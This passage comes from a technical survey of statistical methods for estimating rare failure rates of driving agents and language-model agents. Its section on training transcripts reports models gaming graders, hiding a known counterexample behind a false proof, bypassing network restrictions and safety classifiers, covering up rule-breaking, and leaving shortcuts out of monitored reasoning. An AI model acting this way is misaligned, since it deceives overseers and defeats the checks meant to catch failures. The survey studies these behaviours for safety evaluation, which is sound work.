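The last term accounts for failures that haven't appeared in the test. At 95% confidence, when half the runs are natural, it is about 17/n, nearly six times the 3/n bound for fresh sampling without failures. Showing that p is below 1 in 100,000 with this formula would take more than 1.7 million runs, while 300,000 fresh runs without a failure would be enough. So aimed sampling can give a good estimate from few runs if the predictor is sound, but a guarantee that holds even for a bad predictor can require more runs than fresh sampling.

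The formula does better when failures are more common. Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor that violated its height limits in about 1.37% of runs. Their model of the dangerous region missed some failures. But 85% of the runs came from the natural distribution, so those failures still appeared, with weights of at most 1.18. After a million runs, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for fresh sampling.

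### A floor on the scores and parallel fresh runs

The tester can also set a floor c on the predictor's scores, which keeps every weight at or below 1/c^α in the procedure of Uesato and colleagues. A floor of 0.0001 works almost perfectly in the table because it happens to equal the true failure probability in region B. A lower floor would protect less, and a much higher one would make the test resemble fresh sampling. The tester has to choose the floor without knowing how dangerous the low-scoring tracks are. The nearest-neighbour model for the humanoid has a built-in floor of about 0.03%, because it uses 32 neighbours, each with a weight of at most 1, and a pseudocount of 0.01.

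Some testers fit a normal distribution, or a mixture of several, directly to recorded failures and use it as the proposal. Recorded failures often lie close together, so the fitted distribution can be too narrow. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) consider configurations that are normally distributed in use. In one dimension, the estimate can have infinite variance if the fitted distribution has half the natural variance or less. They prevent this by keeping every component of the mixture wider than that limit. They add that finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number of runs. The example with regions A and B illustrates this, since its variance is finite throughout.

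Uesato and colleagues propose a different safeguard: running fresh sampling alongside the aimed test, with the same number of runs in each. If the fresh runs include at least several failures, the tester reports their failure rate. Otherwise, the tester reports the estimate from the aimed test. This never takes more than twice as many runs as fresh sampling alone. It slightly biases the result in the cautious direction, because the tester uses the fresh estimate only when the fresh runs include enough failures.

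A half-and-half mixture uses the same number of runs as the parallel scheme but keeps all the outcomes instead of ignoring one set. Neither can make up for too few runs. In the example, 1,000 fresh runs would rarely contain several failures, so the tester would normally report the aimed estimate of 0.0001. If they contained none, they would still give an upper bound of 0.3% that doesn't depend on the predictor, and the tester can report that bound beside the aimed estimate.

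## Training transcripts of language-model agents

Language models that use tools also learn by trial and error. In a typical episode, the model receives a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. It writes its reasoning, runs commands, reads the results and submits an answer. A grader, such as a set of automatic tests or another language model, scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training log consists of transcripts, each with the task, the model's written reasoning, its actions, the tools' responses and the score.

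A developer can search an agent's training transcripts for misbehaviour, much as a tester searches a driving log for crashes. Estimating the agent's failure rate from those transcripts is harder than estimating a car's from its driving logs.

### Labels, repeated tasks and missing probabilities

A driving simulator records a failure when a car leaves the road, but a grader records a success when a model rewrites the tests so that they always pass instead of fixing the bug. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the grader. The most worrying episodes can therefore be among those with the highest scores, and finding them requires reading the transcripts. When there are hundreds of thousands of transcripts, researchers usually have another language model read and judge them.

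When a failure is rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose the model games the grader in 0.05% of 300,000 episodes, and the judge catches 90% of those cases but also flags 1% of the other episodes. It will flag 135 real cases and about 3,000 false ones, so the flagged share is about 21 times the true rate. People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts, but they won't see the 15 cases the judge missed.

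Training programs also tend to give the model many attempts at each task, and the model can game a badly written grader on every attempt, so outcomes on the same task are likely to be correlated. Suppose the 300,000 transcripts come from 10,000 tasks with 30 attempts each, and this correlation is 0.3. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 30 attempts at a task carry as much information as about three independent attempts (30/(1 + 29 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1). All 300,000 transcripts then carry as much information as about 31,000 independent ones.

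With DonkeyCar, a tester can draw new tracks from a known generator and correct for uneven sampling with importance weights. For language-model agents, nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will send a particular request. A developer with permission to use real requests can sample them, but still can't calculate how much weight to give each training task.

Reweighting the model's own words is even less practical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a transcript's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 tokens, and the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently and normally with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The mean squared weight is e^25, so about 72 billion logged transcripts would provide roughly as much information as one fresh run.

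### What developers have found in their transcripts

Developers nevertheless read these logs before releasing a model, and some describe the results in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reviewed a sample of transcripts from several stages of training with two analysis tools, Clio and Docent. The review found reward hacking and some tasks that Anthropic had accidentally made impossible. One task was to prove an inequality that is false when x = y = z = −1. The model found this counterexample in its reasoning, then submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning it. Anthropic's account of the review gives examples like this one but doesn't report how often such behavior occurred.

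Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a more systematic review. Anthropic used language models to summarise what it calls a nontrivial fraction of all behaviour from the later part of training. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, then checked every summary for signs such as awareness of being tested, intent to conceal information, or distress. Staff spent several hours reading the transcripts selected this way, plus a small additional sample. They found episodes in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested, but no clear cases of unprompted deception or surprising harmful actions.

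A partial review can easily miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in five episodes and the developer reviews a random 10% of all episodes, there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of the five. Anthropic tested whether a model could exploit this kind of sampling. It told several models that 10% of their runs were tests and asked them to produce a certain word at least once without being caught in those tests. None succeeded when there were more than 1,000 runs in total.

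Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers the monitoring of the model's behaviour during training. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data and shortcut its task, and it succeeded in about 0.01%.

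At those rates, 200,000 transcripts would contain about 100 attempts and 20 successes. A test of 2,000 fresh episodes would contain one attempt on average and probably no successes. The log was therefore very useful for discovering the behaviour. A separate automated audit found the same technique, so the behaviour wasn't confined to training.

There is less evidence on whether such behaviour survived in the released models. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a few earlier versions that covered up rule-breaking. Anthropic saw no clear cases in the final version, and its monitoring of coding work found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, but that Anthropic did not consider the final version completely free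 of reckless and deceptive behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has a section on training data that covers references to graders, reward hacking and lying. Monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting helper agents with those checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

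The difference between any two of these figures does not measure progress, because each is a share of something different. The 0.05% is a share of training episodes, the 0.01% is a share of completions in use, and the one in a million is a share of coding transcripts. The behaviours, monitors and tasks also differed. To show that a behaviour had disappeared, Anthropic would need to run the final model on the same tasks, with the same judge.

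Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) similarly reports that the model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. Those tests covered a different behavior, so they don't show that the model had stopped gaming its grading.

### How training can hide a failure from the log

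OpenAI researchers showed in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that a language model can detect another model's reward hacking far better if it reads that model's reasoning than if it sees only the actions and outputs. The monitor can be weaker than the model it monitors, as GPT-4o was when it monitored o3-mini. But if training also rewards or penalizes the reasoning, the monitored model can learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning while still taking them.

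Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's full safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During it, features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, while hacking-related words became 61% less common in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the drop.

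If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as those typical features, every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run would become 126.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Shortcuts became more common, and unmentioned shortcuts increased fourfold. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would instead conclude that shortcuts had fallen by about 10%, and one who counted hacking-related words would conclude that they had fallen by 61%.

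The failure rate that a reviewer observes is g × s, where g is the share of episodes with the failure and s is the chance that the reviewer spots it. For a car, s stays close to 1 throughout training because the simulator records every crash, however the car drives. Training a language model can change s as well as g. A drop in the observed rate is therefore evidence of improvement only if a separate check, such as inspecting the submitted program, shows that s has stayed the same.

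This kind of mistake also happens in large runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes. The exposure weakens any conclusion drawn from the absence of incriminating text in the reasoning, though the 8% figure doesn't measure how much the reasoning changed as a result.

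Failures can also be missing from a model's written reasoning for other reasons. According to IST, tools that examine a model's internal activity showed Mythos Preview working out how to avoid detection by the grader in one training episode, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises work by the UK AI Security Institute in which a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version led to unfaithful reasoning. *Why do models task game* (2026) finds that models often misreport their work with no sign of a plan to deceive. The reasoning may contain only a remark that it is time to summarise, so a judge looking for bad intentions would find none.

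*Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's policy of using what its monitors find to repair flawed training tasks and not training the model against the monitors directly. Not training against the monitors protects the log as a source of evidence, and repairing the tasks may also remove the opportunity to cheat.

### Training episodes compared with staged tests

One possible advantage of training transcripts over safety tests is that most were not designed to test safety. For example, nobody intended the false theorem given to Claude Opus 4 as a test of honesty, but the model's answer to it was dishonest.

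Models often recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being in an evaluation in 16.6% of the institute's test scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 unambiguously referred to being evaluated in 58% of its tests, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. A year later, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the newest Claude models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent ones. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

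Recognising a test seems to affect how models behave. Anthropic found that models rarely did anything harmful after writing that they were being tested. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour sometimes increased, though never beyond the level of the two older models. A safety test can therefore underestimate the failure rate in use. Discarding the episodes in which the model mentions a test would not fully correct this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

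Training transcripts can also include staged tasks that a model recognizes as tests. One of Anthropic's test sets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a distribution very similar to scenarios used in training. The model's remarks about being tested came mostly from staged training tasks with high stakes and moral choices, and they became more frequent as training went on. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, whether in training, evaluation or deployment. It found that metagaming increased in capability tests and games as well as in alignment tests. A model can learn that a grader will check its answer even on an ordinary coding task that doesn't look like a safety test.

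Training also gives a model unusual incentives, because only the score counts and a flawed grader rewards shortcuts. Suppose one training task in 50 offers a shortcut, and the model takes 2.5% of the shortcuts available. It will game the grader in 0.05% of training episodes. If only one real request in 1,000 offers a similar opportunity, the rate in use will be 0.0025%, so the training rate overstates it by a factor of 20. Training transcripts can also understate misbehavior. An environment with no real customer accounts, for example, provides no evidence about how the model would treat them.

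So the lack of staging in most episodes justifies searching the log for unexpected behaviour, but not trusting the rates of behaviour measured from it. A more direct remedy is to make fresh tests more realistic. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (2026) describes tests built from coding tasks in real internal research projects, with no artificial weaknesses added. They give a misaligned model a realistic opportunity to tamper with a safety monitor, which a model only trying to complete the task would have no reason to take.

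### Sampling from an altered copy of the model

Two methods from 2026 estimate rare failures of language models without using a training log. They deal with different parts of the outcome c(x, Z), where x is the prompt and Z is the randomness in the model's reply. Iterative Unalignment, by Yang and colleagues, keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's random word choices lead to a particular event.

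The method first copies the model and changes the copy's parameters so that the event becomes common. The tester then samples replies from the copy, which serves as the proposal distribution. The importance weight of a reply y is p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the original model's probability of writing y and q(y) is the copy's.

This approach is similar to learning from weaker versions of a driving agent, except that the tester creates the weaker version deliberately. An old checkpoint would usually be a poor substitute because training changed many things about the model besides the failure in question, and those differences would make the importance weights more variable.

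To train the copy, Yang and colleagues need a signal that is informative before the event has ever occurred, which they call a surrogate. If the event is that an agent obtains special permissions and then deletes important data, the surrogate could be the probability of writing a delete command. It can also favour harmless deletions without much consequence, because an exact check later gives them a value of zero. A much more serious problem is a surrogate that does not cover some ways of deleting data, because the copy may then almost never produce them.

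A second term in the training objective penalises the copy for moving too far from the original model, and the program adjusts its strength according to how evenly the importance weights are spread. The relative variance of an estimate from N replies shows why both terms are needed:

[(1 − r)/r + D/r] / N

Here r is the share of the copy's replies that contain the event, and D measures how unevenly the copy has amplified the different ways the event can occur. With 128 replies and an r of 0.5, the relative standard error is about 9% if D is zero and about 40% if D is 10.

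Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as fresh sampling, including the computation needed to train the copy. With GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates made with 128 replies were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. This margin is wide, but fresh sampling would need about 300 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100-million event even once.

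These models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the accuracy of the estimates took so much sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a suitable surrogate for each failure. It estimates the probability of failure for one prompt, not across the requests that users will send. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, well-behaved importance weights don't guarantee that the copy covers every route to the failure. If it misses some, the estimate will usually be too low, as it is when a failure predictor misses a dangerous region.

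### Learning which prompts cause failures

Kim and colleagues studied five-nines reliability, meaning 99.999% correct answers, by varying the prompt. They used nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions. They took a majority vote over repeated answers to each question, and the errors that remained were mostly caused by the question itself.

These errors were surprisingly concentrated. For a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures occurred when the problem used 1 cup of water, because the model unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

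The cross-entropy method samples such values more often. The program starts by choosing every name and number uniformly at random, and after each round it makes the values in the failed questions more likely. Suppose there are ten possible values for the fraction that was 2/7 in 82% of one model's failures. The program will learn to choose 2/7 about 82% of the time, and each failure with 2/7 will then count as 0.1/0.82, or about 0.12 of a failure.

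The program learns a separate distribution for each name or number, so it can't represent every combination exactly. If a model failed only on 35 × 43 and 17 × 29, the program would also generate 35 × 29 and 17 × 43. That would waste half the runs without biasing the estimate.

Taking more votes made the errors more concentrated and the method more efficient. For Qwen on one template, the efficiency gain over fresh sampling rose from 3.7-fold with four votes to 16.4-fold with 16. On the same template, Qwen and gpt-oss-20b-low, a small OpenAI model, were both more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often (on 0.0614% of questions, compared with 0.0254%). These rates are for the majority vote over many answers, so a user who asks only once will see more errors.

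The failure rates that Kim and colleagues measured precisely were mostly between 0.1% and 0.01%, despite the study's title. They excluded model-template combinations that produced too few failures. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a round of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of producing no failures to learn from. A log from a weaker version of the model could supply some early failures, but Kim and colleagues did not try this.

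Their test also depended on two things that are rarely available for an agent with tools. They knew the correct answer to every question, so they needed no judge, and they had chosen the distribution of questions themselves, so they could calculate every weight. A developer could write similar templates for an agent's tasks, for example by varying the file names, permissions and deadlines in a request to clean up a server. The resulting failure rate would apply to requests generated from those templates, but the agent might fail at a different rate on real users' requests.

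## Combining training records with fresh test runs

A tester who can do 3,000 fresh runs but not 30,000 may want to count some logged outcomes as extra evidence about p. The log then affects the estimate itself, as it does in a plain failure count, but fresh runs of the final agent can partly correct the estimate. The tester can combine the logged and fresh outcomes using Bayesian statistics. The tester starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p is before the fresh runs, and updates it with their outcomes to get a posterior distribution.

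### Counting a logged episode as a fraction of a fresh run

For pass-or-fail outcomes, the usual prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(r, s). Its density at p is proportional to

p^(r − 1) × (1 − p)^(s − 1)

The probability of k failures in n independent runs is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying this by the Beta(r, s) prior adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(r + k, s + n − k). The tester adds the failures to the first parameter and the passes to the second. This is the beta-binomial model. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

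After 3,000 clean fresh runs, the uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 3001). The 95% upper bound b solves (1 − b)^3001 = 0.05, which gives 0.0010, practically the same as the 3/n bound. Unlike the 3/n bound, this bound means that, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.0010.

To include the log, the tester can use a power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000 and which is now common in clinical trials. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1. If the log contains k₀ failures in n₀ episodes, the posterior is

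Beta(1 + a k₀ + k, 1 + a(n₀ − k₀) + n − k)

Each logged episode therefore counts as a fraction a of a fresh run. At a = 0 the tester ignores the log, and at a = 1 treats every logged episode as if the final agent had played it. The next table adds 10,000 clean episodes from late in training to the 3,000 clean fresh runs.

| Fraction a | Posterior | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 3001) | 0.0010 |
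| 0.1 | Beta(1, 4001) | 0.00075 |
| 0.3 | Beta(1, 6001) | 0.00050 |
| 1 | Beta(1, 13001) | 0.00023 |

A log can also raise the bound. If those 10,000 episodes had included ten failures, at a = 0.1 they would have added one failure and 999 passes, and the bound would have been 0.0012. *From priors to performance* (2026), an overview of such methods, describes a version with a separate fraction for each old data set, so the last 10,000 episodes could count for more than the 10,000 before them.

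Weighting the training log by the fraction a reduces the log's influence but doesn't correct its errors. If the training tracks were too easy, lowering a reduces the resulting bias without removing it. A clean record may also result from the stopping rule, for example if developers train until the agent passes 100 episodes in a row.

### Why the data hardly determine a

The bound at a = 0.1 is more than three times the bound at a = 1, so a developer who needs to show that p is below 0.0005 will succeed or fail depending on a. A natural option is to estimate a from the data by giving it its own prior and updating it along with p. Statisticians call this a normalised power prior.

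With clean records, the probability of the fresh outcomes for a given a is

(a n₀ + 1) / (a n₀ + 1 + n)

In the example this is 0.77 at a = 1 and 0.25 at a = 0.1, so the data favour full weight over one-tenth weight by a factor of only three. With a uniform prior for a, the central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.10 to 0.98, and averaging over the posterior gives an upper bound on p of about 0.0004. This bound depends mostly on the uniform prior, though it looks like a reasonable compromise.

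More episodes of the same kind would not settle the value of a. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, studied two trials of a drug for diarrhoea, in which 71.5% and 70.9% of patients responded. Even so, the posterior for a hardly differed from the uniform prior. They prove that even with perfectly matching results and unlimited data, the average of a would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6 in the normal model, and approximately so in the binomial one. They explain that the tester is trying to learn how much data sets differ from one another but has only two of them, however many patients each contains. Disagreement is easier to detect. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves for a broad class of models that the posterior for a shrinks to zero if there is any real difference and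 enough data. But when failures are rare, both data sets may contain none even if their true failure rates differ greatly.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best fraction for predicting future outcomes accurately. With a single unknown failure rate, it is

a = 1 / (2 n₀ D + 1)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the logged outcomes differ from the final agent's. If the logged versions failed at rate q, then D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). For q = 0.001 and p = 0.0005, D is about 0.00019. A log of 10,000 episodes should then get a weight of about 0.21, which makes it worth about 2,100 fresh runs. A larger log would add little, because a log of any size is worth at most 1/(2D), or about 2,600 fresh runs.

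This limit applies to any log from versions that differ from the final agent, which is why millions of old episodes can't replace a few thousand new ones. Using the formula is circular, however, because D depends on the unknown p. A rough guess at D is enough for good predictions, since doubling the best fraction reduces accuracy only slightly. But Reznik's criterion is average predictive accuracy, and a safety decision needs particular protection against underestimating p.

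### If the last updates made the agent worse

The danger is greatest when the training log shows very few failures but the final agent fails more often. Suppose the late versions of the agent almost never failed, but the last few updates raised the failure rate to 1 in 2,000. In 3,000 fresh runs, the tester would see 1.5 failures on average.

At a = 1, the upper bound is 0.00023 with no failures, 0.00036 with one, and 0.00048 with two. All three are below the true rate. The chance of seeing at most two failures is 81%, so the bound would be too low in 81% of tests, when it should be too low in at most 5%. At a = 0.1, the lowest possible bound is 0.00075, which is still above the true rate. But if the updates had raised the failure rate to 0.0008, the bound at a = 0.1 would be too low in 9% of tests. With fresh runs alone, the bound is too low in at most about 5% of tests, however the last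 updates changed the failure rate.

The benefit is modest by comparison. Counting 10,000 logged episodes at a = 0.1 saves 1,000 fresh runs, or about eight hours on one simulator at 30 seconds per run.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem when a new version of a program replaces one with a long record of safe operation. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the international standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Under that rule, a training log would not count as evidence, because its episodes come from earlier versions of the agent. Salako and colleagues argue that evidence from a slightly different system is still relevant, though somewhat less so.

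In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, instead of choosing a full prior. The method then gives the worst result across all priors consistent with those beliefs.

For example, a developer might be 90% confident that an agent fails at most once in 100,000 runs, and want to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because an agent barely over the limit is the hardest unsafe agent to detect. The odds that the agent meets the 1 in 1,000 limit start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each run without a failure multiplies them by 0.99999/0.999, so 755 such runs are enough, compared with about 3,000 without the initial belief. Salako and colleagues report the same proportional reduction in testing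 for an autonomous vehicle with a target of one fatal accident in 100 million miles, which needs 75.5 million miles without a fatal accident instead of about 300 million.

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method to an old and a new version of a system. They assume that the new version's test runs are independent and representative of use, and that both versions do the same job under the same conditions. The assessor describes the old version's failure rate with a probability distribution and states a confidence c that the new version is no worse. They assume nothing else about the new version.

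In one example, the old version's failure rate follows a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of 1 in 1,000. The next table gives the new version's expected failure rate, in failures per million runs. For comparison, the second column uses the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one, which is like a power prior with a = 1.

| Clean runs of the new version | Old distribution used as the prior | Worst case, certain of no deterioration | Worst case, 90% confident |
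|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |

A developer can't safely count the old evidence at full weight, even if they are certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. After 100,000 clean runs, counting it fully gives an estimated failure rate about a third of the worst case. If the old version was bad, the new one may have improved just enough to pass most tests, which makes clean runs less informative than they seem. The new version may also be no better than the old one if the old one was already very good.

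If a developer is 90% confident that the new version is an improvement, the worst-case expected failure rate never falls below 86 per million, however many clean runs the new version completes. The remaining 10% of doubt allows for the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is worse. Littlewood and colleagues also compare the number of runs needed with a standard calculation that ignores the old version. At 90% confidence in improvement, reaching the 114 per million in the table takes 100,000 runs, while the standard calculation needs 40,394 to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below that value. A developer who is certain of improvement needs 100,000 runs to reach 26 per million, while the standard calculation needs 175,000. The comparison is rough because one method gives an expected rate and the other a confidence bound, but it shows that adding old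 evidence can increase the number of runs a cautious assessment needs.

Believing that the old version may have been perfect helps far more. In a similar example with 90% confidence in improvement, assuming a 50% chance that the old version was perfect cut the worst case after 10,000 clean runs from 261 to 28 per million. That belief may be reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but it is much harder to defend for a neural network that drives a car.

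### When more clean evidence reduces confidence

Salako and colleagues found that a very long clean record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. For example, a developer might want to show that p is below 1 in 1,000. The developer is 90% confident that each version fails at most once in 100,000 runs, and 95% confident that the final agent is no worse than its predecessor. Under their formula, without any fresh runs, confidence in the claim peaks at about 94% after 4,600 clean logged episodes, then falls to 86% after 100,000 and below 0.1% after a million.

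A million clean episodes suggest that the old version's failure rate was even lower than 1 in 100,000. The stated beliefs leave a 5% chance that the new version is worse, and that 5% could fall entirely on the cases where the old version was nearly perfect. Under the worst prior, it does, so a longer clean record makes the new version look more likely to be worse.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the paradox with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The developer must have the same confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's true failure rate was. In their examples, more failure-free evidence then never lowers confidence in the claim, but without fresh runs even an unlimited log can raise that confidence only to φ.

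To be 99% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, a developer using only fresh runs would need about 4,600 clean ones. With an unlimited clean log as well, the developer would need about 2,400 if φ is 90%, 1,700 if φ is 95%, and none if φ is 99%. Once the log is long enough, the saving depends only on φ.

### Justifying confidence in improvement

Some changes give good grounds for a high φ. If engineers add an independent safety monitor that can only stop the car, the new system should fail only where the old one did, unless the monitor introduces a fault. An ordinary training update gives no such grounds, because it changes the whole network and can make the agent worse on some tracks while making it better on others. For example, the humanoid checkpoints of Uesato and colleagues did not improve steadily.

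Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on this confidence. They suggest that it could be estimated from historical frequencies. For φ = 95%, a developer would need about 59 comparable updates with no deterioration, because even if each update had a 5% chance of deterioration, a streak that long would still occur about 5% of the time. Each comparison would also require measuring two failure rates precisely enough to tell which is lower, which would take far more testing than evaluating the final agent once.

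Even improvements in average reward can be hard to confirm. *SGM* (2025), a paper on systems that modify themselves only after a statistical test, gives an example from LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The modified agent did better in paired comparisons, but after 19 pairs the lower bounds shown for its improvement were still below zero.

Conservative assumptions can still lead to optimistic results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that no single prior is the most conservative for every question, so a prior that is cautious about the expected failure rate can be optimistic about an upper bound. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) conclude that missing detail can cause a similar problem. If a log records that a safety monitor failed but not whether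 it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even a cautious attempt to use the log can produce dangerously optimistic results.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to any model that uses a single failure rate for varying operating conditions, including conservative Bayesian inference. In the pooled example, if one track in 100 is hard in use but none of the 10,000 logged episodes used a hard track, all the evidence about hard tracks comes from about 30 fresh runs. After 30 clean runs, the failure probability on hard tracks could still be as high as 9%, which would contribute 0.0009 to p, about four times the pooled bound of 0.00023. Popov proposes estimating the risk under each condition separately, along with how often each condition occurs.

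### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What it needs | What it can estimate | Usual direction of error | New runs | Could an outside auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling | The final agent and a way to draw configurations as in use | The failure rate, with a valid bound | None on average | About 3/ε clean runs to show p < ε | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Counting logged failures | Logged outcomes | The average failure rate during training | Often too high; too low if the last version is worse or training tracks are easier | None | The count, but not its relevance to the final agent |
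| Reweighting logged episodes | Every action and its probability | The failure rate, if episodes are short and policies similar | Often too low when failures are rare | None | Only with the full log and the checkpoints |
| Ranking, replay and search | Logged failures or a failure predictor | No rate, only examples of failure | Finding nothing can give false reassurance | Often a few dozen per failure or fewer | Yes, by rerunning each failure |
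| Aimed sampling | A predictor and the distribution in use | The failure rate | Usually too low if the predictor misses a dangerous region | 14 to 34 times fewer than fresh sampling in two tasks | Yes, with the predictor and the sampling rule |
| Pooling with a power prior | A comparable log and a value for a | The failure rate and a bound | Too low if the final agent is worse than the log | Up to a × n₀ fewer | The arithmetic, but hardly the choice of a |
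| Conservative Bayesian inference | Justified confidence in improvement | A worst-case expected rate or confidence in a bound | Too high if the beliefs are sound; possibly too low if they are not | Fewer or more than fresh sampling | The arithmetic and the argument, but the confidence remains a judgement |

The developer controls the training log and could leave out a bad stretch of training, or choose how many late episodes to include after seeing where the failures fell, and an auditor might not notice. Aimed sampling requires much less trust in the developer, because the auditor can run the final agent on newly drawn tracks, take some of them from the natural distribution, and calculate every weight independently. Even a predictor designed to mislead would then make the test less efficient without biasing the estimate.

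Pooling is easiest to defend when fresh runs are scarce and the choice of *a* doesn't affect the decision. A tester can report the bound for several values of *a*, including zero, and the smallest *a* at which the claim holds. In the worked example, an *a* close to zero is enough to support the claim that *p* is below 0.001, but the claim that *p* is below 0.0005 requires *a* to be at least 0.3. The auditor can then ask for evidence to support that value.

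### When to use fresh sampling alone

Fresh sampling is the better choice when runs are quick or failures are common. With 100 simulators and 30 seconds per run, 3,000 runs take 15 minutes, less time than Uesato and colleagues needed to train their humanoid predictor. An agent that fails in 5% of its runs will produce about 95 failures in 1,900 runs, which gives a relative standard error of 10% without any assumption about the log.

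Developers also have good reason to do fresh runs after changing the agent or its environment. If they retrain the car, replace its camera or move it to another region, the old log covers a different combination of agent and conditions. They would need fresh runs to justify a value for a, and they could use those runs to measure p directly.

*Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes adjusting a program's old failure rate after a small change by estimating how often the new version behaves differently from the old one on random inputs. People have to check fewer results because the old version serves as a reference. This could help with language-model agents, whose transcripts take a lot of work to judge. It would help little with a simulated car, because the simulator already detects every crash.
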